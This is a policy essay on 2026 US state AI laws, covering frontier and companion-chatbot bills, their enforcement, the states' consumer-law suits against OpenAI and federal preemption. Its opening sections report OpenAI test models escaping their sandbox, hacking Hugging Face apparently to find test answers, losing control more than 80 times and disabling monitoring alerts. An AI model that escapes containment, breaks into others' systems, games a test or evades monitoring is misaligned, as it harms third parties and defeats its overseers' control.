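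OpenAI's models exposed the worst known gap in the frontier law in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their safety filters off. The models found an unknown flaw in the only service connecting their closed test environment to the outside, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's answers.

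The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI in November. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

The chatbot laws did not apply because no user was talking to these models. SB 53 covers internal use, but its incident rule did not clearly require a report because nobody died or was injured. The rule's item on deception does not require an injury. The act excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this test measured hacking, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it writes that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could argue instead that the models exploited a flaw without deceiving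 anyone at the company, or that the incident did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

A later discovery fits the deception item better. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did so deceptively and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it. These reports are confidential, so the public would not necessarily know whether OpenAI filed one.

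According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these events may have been minor, but a law meant to give officials early warning should require companies to report more than the rare case in which someone is hurt. In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. That is a reason to look closely at the amendments OpenAI wants, but a duty to report break-ins would burden competitors very little.

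### Staff whose concern is not catastrophic

Until the first audits under Adam's Law in 2029, employees may be the only people who can tell the state that a company invented its test results, but the act gives them no whistleblower protection of its own.

The general law will help with clear violations, but less with dangers the act doesn't cover. For example, an employee might find that a chatbot is worsening eating disorders in adults. No assessment is required for adults, so her company may have broken no law. Her concern also would not appear in the anonymized yearly figures that California's attorney general must publish from January 2027 on reports from the safety staff whom SB 53 protects.

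### Deleting chats and keeping evidence

Deleting a child's conversations protects her from data thieves, advertisers and embarrassment years later, but it can also destroy evidence of harm from a chatbot. The June 2026 version of Adam's Law would have set children's accounts by default to delete conversations from the operator's systems within 48 hours, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). A family that discovered months of harmful chats would have found only the last two days on the company's servers. The same version would also have required operators to use real-world usage data in their risk assessments.

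The final act requires an operator that learns of a death or serious self-harm to keep the conversations for three years, which helps only if they still exist. Under a better rule, the operator could stop the chatbot from drawing on old conversations but keep an encrypted copy for a few months, which it could open only for the family, a court or an investigator. The period should be short because somebody could still steal the copy.

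Auditors can use test accounts to see how a chatbot responds, so they have less need for children's real conversations. Age checks are harder to audit. New York requires operators to delete most age-check data immediately, so an investigator may be unable to find out why the system classified a 14-year-old as an adult. Investigators could answer most of that question if operators kept a record of the method and result, without the identity document.

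### Monitoring conversations for a crisis

An operator can't refer a suicidal user to help unless software or a person examines what the user writes. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, so a simple keyword search may not be enough. The user loses little privacy if the software only shows them a hotline number, more if the operator tells a parent, and still more if it tells the police.

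The Tumbler Ridge case will add to the pressure for a duty to warn the police, but very few users plan attacks, so even accurate software would mostly flag innocent people. If 10 of 100 million users were planning an attack and the software classified 99.9% of people correctly, it would flag all or nearly all of the 10 attackers and about 100,000 innocent users, or roughly 10,000 for each attacker. Employees could review the flagged conversations before anyone called the police, but they would be reading the private messages of about 100,000 innocent people, many of them novelists, angry teenagers or people with frightening thoughts they would never act on.

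For these reasons, automatic referrals are easier to justify than automatic warnings. If legislators require warnings to the police, the trigger should be at least as narrow as the credible and imminent threat that Adam's Law uses for self-harm.

### Public plans and confidential audits

Both the frontier laws and Adam's Law make companies publish some documents but keep others from the public. Some secrecy is necessary because an audit that explained exactly how to get past a chatbot's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do so, and staff may speak more freely to an auditor whose notes stay confidential.

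But companies also have an interest in hiding failures. The June version of Adam's Law would have given the full audit reports to the attorney general, who would have kept them confidential but could have shared them with prosecutors and, under confidentiality agreements, with researchers. That was a better compromise than the final act, which gives the attorney general a summary written by the company. The public does not need to know how a safeguard failed, but it should at least learn which legal duties a company failed to meet. The attorney general needs the full report to judge whether the public summary is honest.

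### Enforcement of SB 53 and SB 243

Neither SB 53 nor SB 243 seems to have led to a publicly reported penalty or judgment by early December 2026. In February, a watchdog group made the first public allegation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken the act with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

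In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of another violation. It said the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including of the danger of losing control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the commitment is in OpenAI's safety plan, this is the kind of broken promise that SB 53 makes illegal. The allegation also shows how public plans can help outside groups compare what a company promised with what it published.

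After the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that interferes with the rights of the community), but not SB 53.

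The older laws suit the case better than SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and it is doubtful that OpenAI had a duty to report the attack. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up the profits from risky practices, as Boone reported. SB 53 may still matter, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that other laws forbid. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would violate SB 53 if those policies were in OpenAI's safety plan.

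Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI failed to notice its own models attacking another company.

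There is even less evidence of SB 243's effect, because the best-known lawsuits concern events before it took effect in January 2026 and operators have not yet had to file a report. Injured users enforce the act by suing, so its effect will depend on whether lawyers think $1,000 per violation, or a client's actual losses, is enough to justify a lawsuit.

### Eight states use consumer law against OpenAI

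On 14 October 2026 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others, reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violent attacks. Newsroom America notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

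None of the states suing OpenAI has a frontier law like California's. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed chatbot laws, but those had not taken effect when the states sued. The states relied instead on consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Such laws generally prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices, whatever the product.

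Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, summed up the argument: "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans." To prove deception, a state would compare what OpenAI told customers about ChatGPT's safety with how ChatGPT behaved. To prove unfairness, it would typically try to show that the design caused serious harm that users could not reasonably avoid. The state does not have to prove that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot, that a victim was a minor or that more than 50 people died in one incident.

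Consumer law can therefore reach the deluded adult and perhaps the users in the case of 51 deaths. It could also help with the attacker, since the states treat ChatGPT's alleged help in planning shootings as part of the same deception about safety. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that the suits also accuse the company over hacking agents, and hacking is the kind of harm the frontier laws address. One set of lawsuits thus covers both kinds of harm, although the legislatures that tried to do so in a single bill failed to pass it.

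Other governments have made similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June under its deceptive-practices law and also alleged public nuisance. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, concluded that "No law has an AI exemption." Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes an earlier suit by Kentucky as a template for other states. Private plaintiffs have tried more unusual theories. In one suit, they argued that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes that suit and calls the theories in it and similar cases untested.

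The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The sums could be far larger than those in the AI statutes. Newsroom America says the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta, and Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reported that Meta had also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Those cases concerned social media, so they are better evidence of how much a state can gain by winning than of how likely it is to win a chatbot case.

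OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. It also says it wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry". That is a fair criticism of relying on lawsuits, because eight courts may reach different conclusions, a settlement would bind only OpenAI, and a small companion app would learn little about what it has to do. A company that never promises safety is also harder to accuse of deception. Consumer law can punish harms that the new statutes miss, but usually years after the conversation, whereas a crisis protocol applies when a user needs it.

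## How lawmakers chose between the two kinds of bill

By December 2026, twelve states had companion-chatbot laws and three had frontier laws. Only California and New York had both, although Connecticut had put some whistleblower rules from the frontier laws into its chatbot act. There are four possible reasons why more states passed chatbot laws. Harm from chatbots has identifiable victims, voters may worry more about children than about catastrophes, companies may accept chatbot laws more readily, and the White House may have tolerated chatbot laws while fighting frontier laws.

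### More bills in more states

Legislators in far more states tried to regulate chatbots than catastrophic risk from AI. The Future of Privacy Forum counted chatbot bills in 34 states by March 2026. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* listed six states with new bills on catastrophic risk: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah.

Ten states passed their first companion-chatbot law in 2026, or about three in ten of those with bills. Of the six states that IAPP named, only Illinois passed a frontier law. One more success would have doubled that rate to one in three, so six states are too few to show that frontier bills were harder to pass. The two kinds of bill differ more clearly in how many legislators introduced them.

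Legislators in small states may have favored chatbot bills because those bills could do more for local people. Frontier developers publish their safety plans online, so people in Idaho can already read the plans that California requires. But California's chatbot law does not protect a child in Idaho unless the company chooses to apply the same rules everywhere. This explanation is an inference from how the laws work, and confirming it would require legislators' own accounts.

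### What near-unanimous votes conceal

The final votes on the two kinds of law differed little. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026) records that the amendment rewriting New York's RAISE Act passed the Senate 58 to 1, with a smaller share of votes against it than either of California's chatbot laws had.

| Law | Kind | Senate | Lower house | Votes against, as a share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
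| California SB 53, 2025 | Frontier | 29–8 | 59–7 | 15% |
| New York RAISE amendment, 2026 | Frontier | 58–1 | Passed | 2% (Senate only) |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Frontier | 52–5 | 110–0 | 3% |
| California SB 243, 2025 | Chatbot | 33–3 | 59–1 | 4% |
| California Adam's Law, 2026 | Chatbot | 39–0 | 64–4 | 4% |

Sponsors usually narrow a bill before the final vote, so these counts measure support for the narrowed version. SB 243 passed the California Senate in June 2025 with 28 votes in favour and either four or five against (LegiScan gives both figures). Amendments then led Common Sense Media and the state's pediatricians to withdraw their support, but the amended bill got more votes in the Senate in September, with 33 in favour and three against.

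The Senate first passed Adam's Law 39 to 0 on 19 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Legislators then amended it three times, changing the duties it imposed, and the Senate approved the amended bill on 31 August, again by 39 to 0.

The Senate also passed SB 53 unanimously, 37 to 0, in May 2025. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists all ten Republican senators among the yes votes. At that point the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the safety plans and incident reports in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for Assembly members in September, still gave the Senate vote as 37 to 0. When senators voted on the full bill two days later, eight opposed it.

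The counts also leave out members who did not vote. SB 243 passed the Assembly 59 to 1, with the other 20 of the 80 members recorded as absent. They could have been ill, travelling or opposed to the bill but unwilling to vote against it.

Unanimous votes are common in California. On the day it approved Adam's Law, the Senate passed more than a dozen other bills without a vote against, including one on training security guards and one on advertising displays, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026). But the Senate split 28 to 10 on a bill about automated decisions in employment and 29 to 10 on one about notice to workers displaced by technology. Senators of both parties agreed more easily on children's chatbots than on how employers use AI.

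Nor does a lopsided vote in one chamber guarantee a law, as the failures of Tennessee's joint bill and Utah's chatbot bill showed.

### Rules that both parties accept

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), a study of earlier AI laws, helps explain why both kinds of bill drew so few votes against. It combined a survey of state legislators with four case studies. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got 129 replies, from 44 states. Of the respondents, 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. About 45% said they would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, again with no significant difference between the parties.

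The parties disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight or self-regulation by industry. Support for building up the government's own expertise in AI was also about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans.

A 2019 Idaho bill would have required proof that software used in pretrial release decisions was free of bias. Opponents disputed that there was any bias to remove, so the sponsor dropped that requirement but kept one to make the software's documents public. The bill then passed unanimously. In Illinois, a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI analyzes their video interviews won support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made companies report applicants' race.

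Lawmakers chose disclosure over prohibition in both SB 53 and SB 243. SB 53 replaced SB 1047's release ban with a requirement to publish plans. In SB 243, lawmakers removed the rule against manipulative engagement and kept the notices. Neither kind of law deals with racial bias, which divided legislators in Colorado and Illinois.

Fewer than 2% of the legislators replied to the survey, and it predates ChatGPT, so it did not ask about companion chatbots. The case studies still support the main point. But Jacobson and colleagues suggest that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus" that breaks down once legislators propose stricter ones. The minimum safety standards and emergency shutdown powers that California's agencies recommended in November 2026 will test whether support for frontier laws extends to stricter rules.

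### Families at the hearings

Companion-chatbot bills had stronger witnesses than frontier bills did. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that legislators around the country heard accounts at hearings of users who had come to rely on chatbots. Adam Raine's mother, Maria, testified in several states and in Congress. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored New York's law on unsafe chatbot features, introduced her on the Senate floor in May, according to a transcript published by Smith & Moses (2026). Gonzalez said Maria Raine had also worked with the National Association of Social Workers and Common Sense Media. When Adam's Law passed in California, Maria Raine and her husband thanked the legislature in a statement released by Senator Steve Padilla's office.

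Their testimony probably explains much of the difference in the number of bills, but not which bills became law. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 less than two months after the Raines sued. Utah's Doug Fiefia told Adam's story in the House and still could not get a vote on his joint bill. Illinois passed a frontier law even though the harm it covers had no known victims.

Sponsors of frontier bills did draw on families' experiences, though. Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois senator behind SB 315, said that lawmakers could not repeat their approach to social media, according to The X Radio. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, instead told Capitol News Illinois that the bill protected the public against "the most catastrophic risks that advanced AI systems pose".

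### What the polls asked

Polls do little to explain why legislators chose one kind of bill over the other, because voters support both by large margins. A Utah survey found that 90% of voters favoured making AI developers adopt protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children", with 76% strongly in favour. Supporters of the joint bill publicized the result, as reported in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The question combined both subjects, so a voter who cared only about children would have said yes. In the same survey, 71% were more concerned that Utah would regulate AI too little than too much.

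After the White House opposed that bill, the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* concluded from its own survey that the state's voters disagreed. The survey covered 6,200 people nationally, including just over 500 in Utah. A random sample of about 500 people has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, which is too small to change the conclusion when support is near 90%.

Polls in competitive areas have found support for frontier AI rules. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported strong support for a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states in February and also found that they wanted guardrails (*New Polling*, 2026). These polls measure approval of an idea and don't show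 that anyone would change their vote over it.

How much people worry may depend on the kind of harm. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more than talk of human extinction did. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture themselves in an extinction scenario. The researchers work for organizations that want the public to mobilize over AI, so they had a practical interest in which messages work. Their result fits the larger number of chatbot bills, but the frontier laws also cover a cyberattack that does $1 billion in damage, which is easier to imagine than extinction.

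### Companies, coalitions and money

Large AI companies supported both kinds of law once the bills no longer threatened their products. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later supported Illinois's SB 315 and Adam's Law. Anthropic backed SB 53 and SB 315.

Industry acceptance explains what the laws contain better than it explains which subject a state chose. California's governor vetoed the two bills that industry fought hardest, SB 1047 on frontier AI safety and AB 1064 on companion chatbots. Companies found SB 53 on frontier AI and SB 243 on chatbots easier to accept, which left them free to release their products.

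The most ambitious chatbot proposal supports this view. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reported in February that more than 70 groups had endorsed a model bill by the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The bill would have treated chatbots as products, set standards for liability and let a state's attorney general write safety rules. Legislators introduced versions in Arizona and Vermont, but neither is among the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws.

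Nebraska and New York are exceptions. Nebraska's joint bill failed even though nobody testified against it, and New York banned unsafe chatbot features in a law that its supporters said industry had not written.

Few advocacy groups worked equally on both subjects. Common Sense Media concentrated on children, and Economic Security California Action helped sponsor both of Wiener's frontier bills. The groups that supported joint bills came mostly from AI safety. The Secure AI Project and Encode, a youth advocacy group, both endorsed Utah's bill. Adam Billen of Encode argued for it almost entirely as a way to protect families, saying social media had shown that companies could not be trusted to do so voluntarily.

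The two causes had separate lobbies but did not compete for the same legislators, who more often supported both. LegiScan shows that Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the chatbot bill AB 1064, presented Wiener's frontier safety bill, SB 53, on the Assembly floor, and that Wiener later voted for AB 1064. In New York, Alex Bores sponsored both RAISE, a frontier safety law, and the 2026 chatbot law.

The known spending figures are too incomplete to show how much money mattered. OpenAI planned to put at least $10 million into its ballot measure on children's chatbots, about 20 times the total that four industry groups reported spending on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025. Some of the largest companies also failed to stop SB 53 despite spending millions. The threat of a costly ballot campaign may have had more effect, since it ended in a negotiated bill that OpenAI supported.

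### Federal pressure in Republican states

All three states with frontier laws are led by Democrats, while Republican-led Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have chatbot laws. This pattern is the best evidence that the White House influenced lawmakers' choice. MultiState argues that President Trump's December 2025 order "paved the way" for chatbot laws in both parties' states by asking Congress to leave child-safety laws alone.

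The order cannot have started the trend, because New York and California had acted before it. It also deterred states less than its threats suggested. Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, reported in June that states had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that the White House gave no sign of having sued a state or withheld money under the order. The White House had also said that it would not target laws protecting children, so a Republican legislator who wanted to regulate AI had good reason to start with those.

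That assurance was not always enough. In Florida, the House refused to advance a bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis that would have given parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots. Speaker Daniel Perez said Trump had made clear that regulating AI was the federal government's job. DeSantis, also a Republican, replied that the federal government wasn't doing it.

Republican legislators were willing to regulate catastrophic risk. Utah's joint bill passed committee, and Tennessee's passed the full House, with no votes against. But party leaders in Utah, under pressure from Washington, let the bill die. Federal pressure probably explains that failure better than any of the other three explanations. It explains much less in Nebraska, where the committee preferred another senator's chatbot bill.

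### The same choice in Congress

Members of Congress spent much of 2026 deciding which of these state laws to override. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. State laws on the use or deployment of models would remain in force.

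The draft would replace the state frontier laws with a federal one that has many of the same parts. Large developers would publish safety plans, and the thresholds for revenue and catastrophic risk would be nearly the same as SB 53's. The penalty could reach $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, while the same violation might cost only $1 million under SB 53. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards.

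Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although Roll Call found no difference in the text between that and preemption. The chatbot laws would mostly avoid preemption because they regulate products in use, not development. But Adam's Law requires tests before an operator releases a chatbot, and a company might call that a rule on development.

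Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state law into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to urge Trahan not to block state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little in exchange for preemption, arguing that states already did far more for child safety and consumer protection. That objection is weaker against this draft than against a general ban on state AI laws, because the draft leaves most state child-safety and consumer-protection rules in place.

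The same month, the White House offered a different exchange, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). It would support three online safety measures if Congress blocked state AI regulation for three years. The measures were the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital copies of people's voices and faces, and a federal age-verification rule. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the drafting, and free-speech groups objected.

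How much that bargain helped children would depend on how the final text defined state AI regulation. If the definition included chatbot laws, a 14-year-old in Oregon could gain a federal rule on social media but lose the state's rule on what a chatbot must do when she keeps talking about suicide. Congress could avoid that gap by passing its own chatbot law. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced such a bill, the GUARD Act, but MultiState notes that it might also preempt the state laws.

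By September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating a bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar that went further on catastrophic risk than any state had. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

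None of the three state frontier laws includes a power like that, so a state might reasonably give up its disclosure law to get it. Much would depend on details the senators had not settled, including how much power the government would have and who would run the tests. No text was public in mid-September.

Two proposals from November, one by Trahan and the other by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would keep stronger state rules instead of preempting them. The federal standard would then be a minimum, which would answer Carson's complaint. But companies would not get the single set of national rules they want from preemption, since a state could still add an audit requirement, as Illinois did.

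Some state AI laws protect the state's own authority. SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk, and Illinois's SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

### Which harm should come first

Some critics think that laws against AI catastrophes work against people whom AI is already hurting. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, as summarized in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Applied to the states, the complaint is that a legislature can pass a frontier law, announce that it has made AI safe, and leave a suicidal teenager no better protected than before.

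*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people, that tested part of this argument. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasized its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

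The sample was large, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, so this is good evidence about how readers react. But the present harms they studied were ones such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, not chatbots that encourage self-harm. A reader can also worry about two risks at once more easily than a committee can find time to hear two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

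Bills on catastrophic risk do not seem to have crowded out chatbot bills in the states. Ten states have a companion-chatbot law but no full frontier law, while only Illinois has a full frontier law but no companion-chatbot law. When lawmakers did choose one subject over the other, they set aside catastrophic risk. A Nebraska committee replaced Storer's bill on both subjects with a chatbot bill, and in Congress Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

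Some people also suspect that companies encourage talk of catastrophe to avoid rules on the products they sell now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that such talk drives investment, since the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms. But companies can use child safety as well as catastrophe to resist regulation. Critics accused OpenAI, for example, of using a child-safety ballot measure to block stronger child-safety rules.

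The opposite complaint is that chatbot laws don't address the largest risks. *Big bang, low bar* argues that unlikely disasters deserve attention because the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone would use AI to cause a pandemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. That could exceed the toll from chatbots, even though most years would have no such pandemic.

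But nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and at 1 in a million the expected toll is one death a year. A legislator also has to consider how much a particular bill would reduce the risk. A law that makes companies publish their plans might reduce it only slightly, whereas a crisis referral might help a particular teenager next month. This is a stronger argument for chatbot bills than the claim about distraction, but it applies mainly to weak frontier laws and wouldn't count against an effective test that kept a dangerous model from release.

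*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people who worry about one kind of harm tend to worry about the other as well. California's experience fits this view. Its legislature passed laws of both kinds in 2025, with many of the same legislators voting for both, and in September 2026 Newsom signed Adam's Law and ordered work on stronger frontier rules within weeks of each other. States have rarely had to give up one kind of law to get the other. Congress might have to, because the White House's offer would require giving up state AI laws in return for protecting children online.
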